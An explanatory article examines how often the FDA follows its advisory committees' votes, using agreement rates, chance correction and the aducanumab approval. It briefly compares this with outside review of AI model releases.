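# Non-binding expert review and how often decision-makers follow it, from FDA advisory committees to AI

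## Advisory review and how to measure whether it is followed

Advisory review is the assessment of a proposed decision by experts whose conclusion the decision-maker is legally free to reject. Governments use it when they license medicines, set vaccine schedules, limit air pollution and fix fishing quotas. Drug makers ask outside panels to monitor clinical trials, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let outside teams test some models before release. The US federal government had about 1,000 advisory committees in any given year around 2011, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Under a law Congress passed in 1972, their function "should be advisory only", and the official or agency involved decides the matter (U.S. Code, *Federal Advisory Committees*, 2023).

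Much of the research on such advice concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) traces the agency's use of outside advisers to the 1960s. A 1962 law required the FDA to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety, but the agency lacked the staff to do so. Between 1966 and 1970, expert panels reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations that it had approved on safety alone. The FDA later built up its own expertise but kept consulting outsiders, and by 2023 it had 34 standing committees. The committees evidently had purposes besides filling gaps in knowledge, and Daval and Kesselheim list transparency, credibility and accountability among them. An agency that wants credibility from its advisers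 has a reason to care which questions it asks them.

### Who advises, who decides and who gains

Any advisory review involves an adviser, a decision-maker and a party that gains from approval. At the FDA, these roles are separate. An advisory committee of outside physicians, statisticians and other specialists gives the advice, usually meeting in public and often voting. The FDA makes the decision. The sponsor, the company that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval, earns the revenue if the drug is approved. Committees also include a drug industry representative, who joins the discussion but doesn't vote.

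The FDA has no drug of its own to sell, but its separation from sponsors is not perfect. Sponsors pay user fees that fund part of the agency's work, and critics have long suspected that the money buys favourable treatment. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 empirical studies of what influences the agency apart from trial data. One study raised the possibility of collusion through fees. Another found no evidence that larger or more politically active firms had benefited more than others after fees were introduced.

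The US Department of Energy is in a more awkward position because it is responsible for both the country's defense nuclear facilities and their safety. An independent federal body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), advises the Secretary of Energy, whose role DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) describes as "operator and regulator". The Secretary weighs the board's safety recommendations but must also find the money for them and keep the weapons stockpile supplied.

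The overlap between who decides and who profits goes further in AI, because the company that trains a model usually decides whether to release it and then collects the income, while outside testers advise. A regulator loses no sales by rejecting a drug, so a high rate of regulators following advice is weak evidence that AI developers will do the same.

### From advice to binding approval

Reviews differ in how much they oblige the decision-maker to do, and FDA advisory committees come close to pure advice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, the FDA Commissioner has "sole discretion" over what action to take on any matter a committee considers. Under the Code's *Scope*, the Commissioner also has discretion over whether to hold a committee hearing. A 1997 law does require the FDA to document the rationale for its final decisions on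 committee recommendations. But Daval and Kesselheim found that the agency does not routinely give reasons for what it does with the advice, and that when it turns a drug down it does not respond to the committee's recommendation at all.

A duty to give reasons, that is, a rule that a decision-maker who rejects advice must explain why in writing, takes the arrangement one step further. The Safety Board and the Secretary of Energy work under an unusually detailed version, which the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the provisions next to it set out:

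1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft of its recommendation at least 30 days before the final version, and the Secretary may comment.
2. The Board transmits the final recommendation and publishes it, with a request for public comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or up to 90 if the Board grants more time, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing, in whole or in part.
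4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board either reaffirms the recommendation or revises it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with the reasoning and report both to committees of Congress.

The Secretary can still reject a recommendation, but the procedure makes this harder because the refusal is attributed, dated and published with its reasoning. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, a plan for carrying it out is due within 90 days, and if the work then takes more than a year, the Secretary must tell Congress why. For an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President decides instead. The ordinary publication rules do not cover classified information, which is an important limit in this field.

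The Environmental Protection Agency has a comparable duty towards its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. According to Daval and Kesselheim, when the agency proposes an air-quality standard that differs from the committee's advice, it must identify the difference and explain the reason for it.

Binding approval is the opposite of advisory review, and the FDA's licensing of drugs is an example. The U.S. Code prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval of its application is in effect. A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA can ask for a hearing, but it cannot sell the drug just by explaining why it disagrees. The same drug can go through both kinds of review, with an advisory committee giving an opinion that the FDA is free to reject and the FDA then making a decision that binds the company. People who propose "an FDA for AI" sometimes mean an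 advisory committee and sometimes a licensing agency, which would be very different institutions.

### The default

The default is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. For a new drug, the default is that it stays off the market. The law gives the FDA 180 days, or longer if it and the applicant agree, to approve an application or offer a hearing on it, but a missed deadline does not count as approval.

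A drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it, but a developer can generally release an AI model unless someone stops it. If expert reviewers advise waiting in both cases and the person in charge never reads their report, the drug stays off the market and the model is released on schedule.

The default also affects what researchers can see. To allow a drug that its advisers opposed, the FDA must issue an approval, and it must publish the documents behind the approval of a novel drug. A developer that releases a model against advice need not issue anything, and if the advice was private, outsiders cannot count the case. A low number of recorded departures from advice would therefore be weaker evidence that advice is followed in AI than at the FDA.

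The default reverses once a drug is on the market. An approved drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so a committee that recommends a new warning or a withdrawal faces much the same default as someone who advises against keeping an AI model in service.

### Counting agreement and departure

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the advice. A departure is a decision that goes against the advice. In a permissive departure, the decision-maker allows something the advisers opposed or declines a restriction they recommended. In a restrictive departure, the decision-maker refuses or delays something the advisers supported. The distinction matters because a permissive departure may expose people to a harmful or useless product, while a restrictive one may keep a good product from them.

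An agreement rate can only count advice that a decision can either follow or not follow. Daval and Kesselheim call such votes "confirmable", such as a vote on whether the agency should approve a drug. They contrast this with asking an FDA panel what industry or the agency could do to ease patients' access to certain medical devices, since no later decision can agree or disagree with the answer. The committee that advises Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, votes on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2018 its members gave an average of 3.78 when asked how confident they were that the evidence supported minimum surgical volumes for hospitals starting a heart-valve programme. Researchers have to decide for themselves whether a given policy follows that score. About a fifth of FDA drug committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 had no vote on a regulatory question, so they are excluded from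 any agreement rate.

The measured rate of agreement also depends on how long after the vote outcomes are counted. A sponsor may win a favourable vote, be refused approval, run another trial and get approval three years later. The case is a restrictive departure if counted after one year but agreement if the later approval is included. Daval and Kesselheim used both counts for new drugs, and the share of favourable votes that ended in approval was more than ten percentage points lower at one year than in the longer count.

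### Chance agreement

Some agreement would occur even if the decision-maker never looked at the advice. Chance agreement is the rate to expect if advice and decisions were unrelated but each kept its own share of yes and no. If advisers say yes in a share *a* of cases and the agency says yes in a share *d*, then

chance agreement = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*).

The left-hand product is the share of cases in which both happen to say yes, and the right-hand one the share in which both happen to say no. Take invented numbers, with advisers and agency each saying yes 90% of the time. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. For 100 imaginary drugs the outcomes would look like this:

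| | Agency approves | Agency refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisers in favour** | 81 (agreement) | 9 (restrictive departure) |
| **Advisers against** | 9 (permissive departure) | 1 (agreement) |

If an agency and its advisers each said yes 90% of the time, their decisions would match 82% of the time by chance, even if the agency never read the advisers' report. If each said yes half the time, the figure would be 50%. An observed agreement rate of 85% is therefore only slightly above chance in the first case but far above it in the second.

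Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two sides would agree 82% of the time by chance and are observed to agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

A single overall rate can also mislead in a simpler way. Suppose the advisers favour 90 of 100 drugs and the agency approves all 100. Agreement is 90%, higher than in the table, although the agency has overridden every negative vote. Kappa correctly comes out at zero, because chance agreement is also 90%. Reporting the agency's decisions separately for favourable and unfavourable votes avoids the problem. Published overall rates for the FDA, which run from 78% to 88% in the studies that Daval and Kesselheim discuss, can mislead in the same way.

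### Why high agreement need not show influence

Agreement well above chance means that advice and decisions are related, but the advice may still have changed nothing. Forrest and colleagues make this point about the FDA literature, in which several independent teams found close agreement between votes and approvals. Only one of the 15 studies was designed to estimate the votes' influence rather than just document the agreement. Agreement can be high without influence for at least four reasons.

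Advisers may predict the decision. FDA committee members receive briefing materials and hear a presentation from agency staff before they vote, so they can often guess which way the agency is leaning. Advisers who want to be taken seriously, or to be asked again, have some reason to stay near that position. The nuclear procedure gives the Board a similar chance to anticipate the decision, because the Secretary comments on its draft. If the Board softens a recommendation in response and the Secretary then accepts it, the public record will show agreement even though the Board was the one that changed its position.

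Decision-makers may control what their advisers review. FDA leadership decides whether to convene a committee and what to ask it, and FDA staff write the voting questions. An agency can consult its advisers when it expects their support and decide the other cases alone. Forrest and colleagues conclude that, to the extent the FDA does this, the agreement in the studies "may be partly artifactual". Selection could also lower the agreement rate, because agencies tend to consult on hard cases, where disagreement is more likely. The agreement rate alone does not show which effect is stronger.

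The agency may also choose the advisers, and an official who appoints people of similar outlook will hear similar opinions. Congress recognized this problem, and the U.S. Code calls for committees with a fair balance of viewpoints and for provisions to ensure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. These requirements cover composition and process, but the agency still appoints the members.

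Finally, advisers and decision-makers may agree because they read the same evidence. If a large, well-run trial shows that a drug saves lives, a competent committee will vote for it and a competent agency will approve it, and either would have done so without the other. This is the most innocent explanation and probably accounts for much of the agreement in easy cases. It is also hard to control for statistically, and Forrest and colleagues note that few of the studies took account of the clinical evidence alongside the other factors they tested.

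The one study built to estimate influence, by the political scientists Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer, covered 1997 to 2006. They modelled the FDA's prior choice of whether to consult a committee, as well as the approval decision and the time it took. A larger share of votes in favour went with a higher probability of approval and, in a separate model, with faster approval. This is better evidence than a simple agreement rate because it addresses how the FDA selects cases for committee review. The data are still observational, however, and unmeasured differences in drug quality could produce part of the effect. Forrest and colleagues want designs that imitate randomisation. It would also help to study cases in which the decision-maker states a position before receiving advice and then changes it. A procedure like the Safety Board's, with a written first response and a written final decision,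 at least records such changes.

Agreement rates also don't show whether the advisers or the agency judged correctly. Both can make the same mistake, and an agency that overrules its advisers may turn out to be right about the drug. Finding out requires evidence from after the decision, such as later trials, safety warnings and withdrawals. Little of the research uses such evidence, but Daval and Kesselheim cite one analysis of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009 that examined later safety. In that analysis, consulting a committee was associated with fewer safety problems after approval when the committee had few or no conflicts of interest.

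## How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

FDA advisory committees leave an unusually full public record, including the documents members read, meeting transcripts and vote results. Several research teams have compared the votes with the agency's later decisions, and all found that the FDA usually followed the advice. When it didn't, one team concluded that the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers, while another team, which studied many of the same meetings, concluded that it was usually more willing to approve.

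### How a meeting runs

Officials at the FDA centre responsible for a product set the agenda and write the questions members will vote on. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the agency must announce the meeting at least two weeks ahead, and it sends members briefing documents two or three weeks before the meeting and posts them online at least 48 hours before. Most meetings since the COVID-19 pandemic have been by video, and anyone can watch them live.

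At the meeting, the sponsor presents its trial results and argues for approval. FDA reviewers then give their own reading of the data. By this point they have finished an initial review and identified where they want outside help, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, an analysis by Ma, Singh and colleagues for the consulting firm McKinsey.

A public hearing, typically an hour long, gives short speaking slots to private individuals who have signed up in advance. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) noted that some groups use the hearing to argue against approval, citing the FDA's own standards and the data. But patients who had bad experiences with a drug may not turn up. The National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* makes the stronger complaint that numerous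 committee members admitted voting for products of doubtful efficacy because they feared looking indifferent to suffering patients. These recollections are second-hand, and there is no count of how many votes this fear affected.

Patients also have a small share of the vote. Daval and Kesselheim cite an analysis of drug meetings from 1997 to 2012 in which experts cast 88% of the votes, consumer representatives 7% and patient representatives 5%. Compared with permanent expert members who had no conflicts of interest, patient representatives had 26% to 54% higher odds of voting for approval, and consumer representatives had 25% to 30% lower odds.

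After the hearing, members discuss the FDA's questions and vote. Until 2007, they voted aloud in turn, so the last to speak knew how everyone else had voted. They now vote electronically, all at the same time, and usually explain their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and compares those before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from around 45% to 26%. Discussions covered more topics, members directed more of their questions to each other, and speaking time became more equal. Statistically, the wider discussion accounted for most of the fall in unanimity. A plausible reason for the wider discussion is that members who can't see their colleagues' votes have to ask them what they think.

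After the voting method changed, the drugs that committees recommended were also less likely to later leave the market over safety or efficacy, or to acquire a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. The voting method may not explain all of this improvement, because a 2007 law also capped the proportion of advisers who could serve despite a financial conflict.

After the meeting, the FDA resumes its review and can approve the product, refuse it or ask the sponsor for more data. The committee has no further role unless the agency calls it back.

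### Four counts of agreement

Ma and colleagues began with the 543 drug meetings held from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 190 concerned a first application for a single drug, and at 63 of the 190, members voted on whether the FDA should approve it. At the others, they voted on something else or did not vote. The committees endorsed 49 of the 63 drugs by simple majority, and the FDA approved 43 of those (88%). Of the 14 drugs the committees did not endorse, the FDA did not approve 12 (86%). Because this group was so small, one different decision would have changed its percentage by seven points.

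Ma and colleagues also found that committees endorsed about the same share of drugs as the FDA approves overall, roughly three quarters, and inferred that the agency was not mainly sending them clear successes or clear failures. This is weak evidence because the endorsement rate comes from the minority of meetings with a direct vote on approval, and two groups of drugs can have the same approval rate even if one contains much harder cases.

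Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, counted more kinds of decision, including those on medical devices, new uses for products already on sale, and safety measures. Of 759 meetings from 2008 to 2015, 404 involved a vote, and they analysed 376 of these. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 83 of the 376, or 22%. In BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* (2019), Zhang said she had often heard the agreement rate quoted as above 90%. The count reduces each meeting to a single up-or-down question, so it misses any hesitation that members expressed alongside their votes, as she acknowledged to Brennan (2019) in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

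*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The researchers took the majority vote in the minutes as the recommendation, then searched FDA databases, drug labels and press releases for what the agency did. If a committee voted on several questions about a drug, they counted the recommendation as favourable if any answer was favourable, which slightly biases the count towards favourable recommendations. They excluded five tied votes, eight votes superseded by a second vote on the same drug, and three cases they could not classify.

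Of the remaining 298 votes, the FDA followed 262, or 88%. The rate was similar for first approvals (182 of 207), new uses of approved drugs (51 of 57) and safety actions (23 of 26). The yearly rate stayed fairly steady, with a low of 73% in 2014, even as the FDA held fewer meetings.

Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, tracked 88 votes on drugs for 12 months each. The FDA acted in line with 75 of them, or 85.2%. The researchers counted three tied votes as departures, though a tie gives the agency no majority to follow. Without the ties, the rate is 75 of 85, or 88%.

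The study mainly compared the votes of temporary and permanent committee members. Half of the voting members were temporary, chosen for their expertise on the topic of a particular meeting. If only temporary members had voted, the FDA would have agreed with 87.5% of the results, compared with 80.7% if only permanent members had voted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they favoured putting the drug on the market or keeping it there in 9 of 11 cases. The majority of permanent members did so in a little over half of their 17 disagreements.

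| Study | Meetings held | Votes counted | Time allowed for the FDA to act | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63 on first approvals of drugs | More than a year | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 on drugs and devices | About a year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 on drugs | Until November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 on drugs | One year | 85% |

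Other counts fall in or near this range. Daval and colleagues cite a study of new drugs from 1997 to 2006 that found disagreement in 28% of cases, and another of 133 approval decisions from 2017 to 2022 that found agreement in 86%. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the FDA approved a product against a negative vote only six times in six years.

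### Whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers

Zhang and colleagues found 83 cases in which the FDA departed from its committee's advice, and in 62 of them (75%) the agency was more restrictive than the committee. Daval and colleagues found 25 departures on first approvals, and in 20 of them (80%) the agency was more permissive. The results differ mainly because Zhang's team counted what the FDA had done within about a year of the vote, while Daval's main figures include decisions up to November 2022, more than 12 years after the earliest meetings.

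Daval and colleagues also counted first approvals at one year, so the two methods can be compared on nearly the same votes. The later count leaves out eight votes that were each superseded by a second vote.

| First approvals, meetings of 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable votes | 149 | 147 |
| – FDA approved the drug | 127 (85%) | 142 (97%) |
| – FDA had not approved it (restrictive departure) | 22 (15%) | 5 (3%) |
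| Unfavourable votes | 66 | 60 |
| – FDA had not approved the drug | 58 (88%) | 40 (67%) |
| – FDA approved it (permissive departure) | 8 (12%) | 20 (33%) |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

At one year, 22 of the 30 departures (73%) were restrictive, almost the same as Zhang's 75%. By November 2022, only 5 of 25 were restrictive and most were permissive, though the overall agreement rate had barely changed.

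A longer follow-up can only make the FDA look more lenient, even if its policy never changes, because a drug's status in these counts changes only from unapproved to approved. A late approval turns a restrictive departure into agreement if the advisers had favoured the drug, and turns agreement into a permissive departure if they had opposed it. In Zhang's data, too, the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products that it had held back after a favourable vote.

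A one-year limit better measures whether the FDA heeds its advisers, though neither cut-off is definitively correct. The one-year limit captures the agency's response to the advice on roughly the evidence the committee saw. A longer limit shows what eventually happened to the drug, often after new trials.

Even at one year, the 75% figure makes the FDA look stricter than it was, because committees vote yes much more often than no, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter than its advisers than to be more lenient. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports Zhang's finding that the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers after 23% of favourable votes and less restrictive after 19% of unfavourable ones. Daval's one-year figures, 15% and 12%, are also close.

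A plausible explanation for the remaining tilt towards caution is that the FDA can ask the sponsor for more information or another study, while a committee has to vote on the day with the data it has. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives the agency a way to reduce uncertainty that its advisers lack. If so, many of the cases where the FDA was more restrictive than its committee were postponements, which fits with the 29 later approvals.

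The different years covered probably explain much of the gap between Zhang's 78% agreement rate and Daval's one-year rate of 86%, though Zhang's study also included devices and more safety disputes. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, almost half of the cases in Zhang's study where the FDA was more restrictive than its committee came in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than 10% came in the last two years of the study. Daval's data begin in 2010, so they exclude the years with the least agreement.

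### Agreement beyond chance

Daval's count of first approvals at November 2022 gives the figures needed to correct the agreement rate for chance:

| | FDA approved | FDA had not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee in favour** | 142 | 5 | 147 |
| **Committee against** | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | 162 | 45 | 207 |

The two sides agreed on 142 + 40 = 182 of 207 drugs, or 87.9%. Committees voted in favour of 147 of 207 drugs (71.0%), and the FDA approved 162 (78.3%). Chance agreement is therefore

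0.710 × 0.783 + 0.290 × 0.217 = 0.556 + 0.063 = 0.619, or about 62%.

Cohen's kappa is then

(0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.260 / 0.381 = 0.68.

Agreement between the FDA and its committees was about two thirds of the way from chance (0) to perfect (1). With 207 drugs, sampling error alone would allow a value from about 0.57 to 0.80.

The FDA approved 20 of the 60 drugs the committees opposed. If it had ignored the committees and had no information in common with them, it would have approved about 47, because it approved 78% of all the drugs.

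The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.67 for the 63 drugs that Ma and colleagues studied, although the committees, the period and many of the FDA's officials were different. Daval's one-year figures give 0.69. The kappa for first approvals was therefore almost the same at one year as in November 2022, even though most departures were restrictive at one year and permissive in November 2022. Kappa treats both kinds of departure alike, so it can't show whether an agency departs from advice in the more dangerous direction.

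Zhang's published percentages suggest about 265 favourable and 111 unfavourable votes, which would give a lower kappa of about 0.5. The gap between 78% and 88% agreement is larger after correcting for chance agreement.

### Split votes

The FDA is more likely to follow an advisory committee's recommendation when more of the committee's members agree. Zhang and colleagues measured consensus as the proportion of members who voted with the majority, and found a strong association between low consensus and FDA departures from the recommendation (p < 0.001). Agreement rates count an 8 to 7 vote the same as a 15 to 0 vote, although the closer vote gives the agency much weaker guidance. Daval and colleagues excluded five tied votes, and the FDA approved the product in four of those cases.

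Ma and colleagues also found that the FDA approved drugs faster when more committee members supported them. The median time to approval was 140 days when at least two thirds of members supported a drug, 191 days when between one third and two thirds did, and 699 days when fewer did. The last figure is based on very little data, since the FDA approved only two drugs in the study that a committee had not endorsed.

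The FDA may give more weight to a united committee, but split votes may also reflect ambiguous evidence. If a trial's results can be read two ways, experts will divide, and officials who read the same results independently will sometimes disagree with a narrow majority. The FDA would then agree more often with united committees even if it ignored the vote count. Zhang's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

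The team found no association between the FDA's departures from committee advice and committee members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements by public speakers. Nor did it find one with unmet medical need, which it judged by whether a drug treated a rare disease or had used one of the FDA's special programmes. These results cover only disagreement between the FDA and its committees. If emotional testimony pushed both towards approval, they would agree just as often. The finding on public speakers is therefore compatible with committee members' admissions that patients had swayed their votes.

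### Safety actions

The FDA's record on safety advice looks different from its record on approvals. A safety action is a step such as adding a warning to a label, restricting how doctors may prescribe a drug or withdrawing it from sale. Zhang and colleagues found 27 votes on such actions, and the FDA departed from the advice in 13 of them (48%). In 12 of the 13, it had not taken a recommended action within a year. Brennan and BioWorld report enough detail to break the departures down by type:

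| Type of vote | Votes | Restrictive departures | Permissive departures | Share of votes not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 271 | 48 | 8 | 21% |
| New use of an approved product | 78 | 13 | 1 | 18% |
| Safety action | 27 | 1 | 12 | 48% |
| All | 376 | 62 | 21 | 22% |

In all three rows, the FDA usually departed from advice by not acting. It did not approve 61 products or new uses that committees had supported, and it did not take 12 safety actions that they had recommended. These make up 73 of the 83 departures, or 88%. In the other ten, it took a step that its advisers had opposed. The FDA looks strict in the first two rows and lenient in the third because inaction protects patients from the risks of unapproved products and uses but leaves them exposed to the risks of drugs already on sale.

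Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA may hold back from new actions to preserve its credibility. A safety warning on a drug the agency approved could look like an admission of error. This is a hypothesis, and simpler causes would produce the same numbers. Changing a label takes work and negotiation, and the agency may want more data before it acts.

Daval and colleagues found much higher agreement on safety, with the FDA following 23 of 26 votes. In the other three cases, it declined to add warnings against epidural steroid injections for pain, to change the dosage instructions for acetaminophen, and to end over-the-counter sales of two inhaled drugs. Part of the gap between the two studies is probably again due to how long each waited for the FDA to act. If the FDA added a warning 18 months after the vote, Zhang's team would have counted a departure and Daval's an agreement. The samples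 also differ, because Zhang's included medical devices, and both are small enough for a few decisions to change the results noticeably.

On safety questions, counting agreement over a longer period can hide the harm caused by delay. Patients keep taking the drug while the agency decides, so a warning issued two years late counts as agreement even though patients went without it for those two years.

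Daval's team looked separately at votes on whether to withdraw accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on early evidence on the condition that the company confirms the benefit later. The agency followed six of the eight votes. In the other two, the committee voted to keep two cancer uses of the drug atezolizumab, but the FDA asked for their withdrawal.

### What a vote against approval does

The FDA usually takes much longer to approve a drug after a negative vote. Among drugs that the agency eventually approved, Daval and colleagues found a median of 74 days between a favourable vote and approval, compared with 700 days after an unfavourable one. A quarter of the drugs with unfavourable votes were approved within 295 days, while another quarter took more than 1,567 days, or over four years.

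These medians leave out drugs that were never approved, which were far more common after a negative vote. Survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event that may not happen, can include them. In that analysis, among drugs still awaiting approval at any given point after the meeting, those with a favourable vote were about nine times as likely to be approved then as those with an unfavourable vote (hazard ratio 9.42, 95% confidence interval 5.99 to 14.80).

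A delay of nearly two years can cost a sponsor a great deal in lost sales, so an unfavourable vote matters even when the FDA eventually approves the drug. But the vote may not have caused the delay, because committees tend to reject drugs with weak evidence, whose sponsors would often have needed to run another trial anyway.

The FDA seldom took the new evidence back to its advisers. It held a second vote on eight drugs, six of which had failed the first time. All six passed the second vote, and the FDA then approved all eight. It approved another 20 drugs with only a negative vote, without convening a second committee. Forrest and colleagues interpret this as managing reputational risk, since a second meeting would expose a controversial reversal to outside scrutiny. Daval's figures are consistent with that interpretation, but also with officials finding the new data convincing and seeing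 no need for another meeting.

*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes a commentary that Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, published with the study. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that its committees supported but held back only 67% of those they opposed. Kanter reasoned that if the agency only wanted to know whether to approve a drug, it should follow a no about as reliably as a yes. She suggested that the FDA is really asking its advisers, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" On this view, a no vote gives the agency and the sponsor a list of problems to solve.

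Kanter did not treat a lean towards approval as a fault in itself, since it may reflect the public's willingness to accept more risk for quicker access to new treatments. She would be deeply concerned if it came from the drug industry's influence.

Her interpretation fits the 700-day delay well, which is long enough for many sponsors to answer at least some of a committee's objections. But the gap between 97% and 67% is weaker evidence that the FDA leans towards approval than it appears, because it depends on the long follow-up. At one year, the FDA had followed 85% of the favourable votes and 88% of the unfavourable ones, which shows no preference for approval. The gap opened later, as sponsors returned with more data, and a neutral agency would also approve some of those drugs.

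Kanter's reading is more persuasive as an account of how the FDA uses advice than as evidence of bias. Testing for bias would require knowing what data the agency had when it approved each drug. Some committees voted to delay a decision until a particular trial reported results. Daval and colleagues describe three such cancer treatments, one of which the FDA approved after waiting for the results and two of which it approved before the results came in.

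## Drugs the FDA approved after a negative vote

Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, describes a *Health Affairs* study by Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues, which identified 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Committees had reviewed 114 of them before approval and voted against ten. Judging whether the FDA had good grounds for overriding its committees requires looking at individual drugs. The most recent of the ten is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its history is unusually well documented because Congress later obtained internal papers from both the FDA and the drug's manufacturer.

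### Two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes plaques of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, Study 301 and Study 302, which compared a low and a high dose with placebo over 18 months in patients with early symptoms. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail.

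The trials gave conflicting results when Biogen analysed all the data collected by then. The main measure was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning where higher is worse. In Study 302, patients on placebo worsened by an average of 1.74 points, and those on the high dose by 0.39 points less, a 22% reduction (p = 0.012). In Study 301, patients on the high dose did 2% worse than those on placebo. In the FDA's summary memo, Dunn (2021), the head of its Office of Neuroscience, called Study 302 highly persuasive "on face" and Study 301 clearly negative.

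FDA reviewers looked for differences between the trials that might explain the conflict. Nine patients in the high-dose group of Study 301 had declined exceptionally fast, compared with four or five in every other group. Leaving out the fast decliners turned the 2% disadvantage into a 6% advantage, still far short of the 22% advantage in Study 302. Biogen had also raised the dose for some patients partway through, and Study 302 benefited more because of when its patients enrolled. Patients in Study 301 who could have received the full course of high doses did about as well as similar patients in Study 302.

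Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician on the review, did not accept these explanations. He held that only the analyses planned in advance were valid, and that later exploration of the data could not cancel a negative trial. He also found evidence in Study 301 against the dosing theory. The low dose had done slightly better than the high dose, and patients without a gene variant called ApoE ε4 had benefited less than carriers, even though the trial had assigned them the full dose from the start.

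The drug also commonly caused brain swelling or small bleeds, which appeared on scans in 41% of patients on the high dose and 10% of those on placebo. About three quarters of the affected high-dose patients had no symptoms, but some may have guessed that they were taking the drug, which could have influenced their scores. FDA reviewers tested this by excluding all results recorded after such a scan, and the benefit in Study 302 rose from 22% to 33%. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the positive result, though the test excluded about 40% of the high-dose data.

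### The vote of November 2020

The advisory committee on nervous system drugs met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
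| Is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

None of the voting questions on aducanumab directly addressed whether the FDA should approve it, and this was not unique to that drug. Carome (2022) notes in *Outrage of the Month* that the Health Affairs team found wide variation in the wording of voting questions, some of which never directly addressed approval.

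The members had also read a briefing document that FDA staff and Biogen wrote together, although the agency normally writes its own assessment, separate from the sponsor's. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the agency had used a joint document only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses and, at the agency's request, moved a paragraph by FDA staff to Biogen's section. The statisticians who doubted the drug received a draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

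An internal FDA review later concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's own reviewers disagreed, and that the document leaned towards approval. If it did lean that way, the vote is stronger evidence against the drug than the tally alone, because the members rejected the case for approval after reading a favourable version of it.

### The switch to accelerated approval

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval, a separate route for serious diseases, allows the FDA to rely on a surrogate endpoint. Cavazzoni, in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, defines this as a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan, that is thought to predict clinical benefit but does not itself measure it. The drug's effect on the marker must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. If the later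 trial that the company must run fails to confirm the benefit, the FDA can act to remove the drug.

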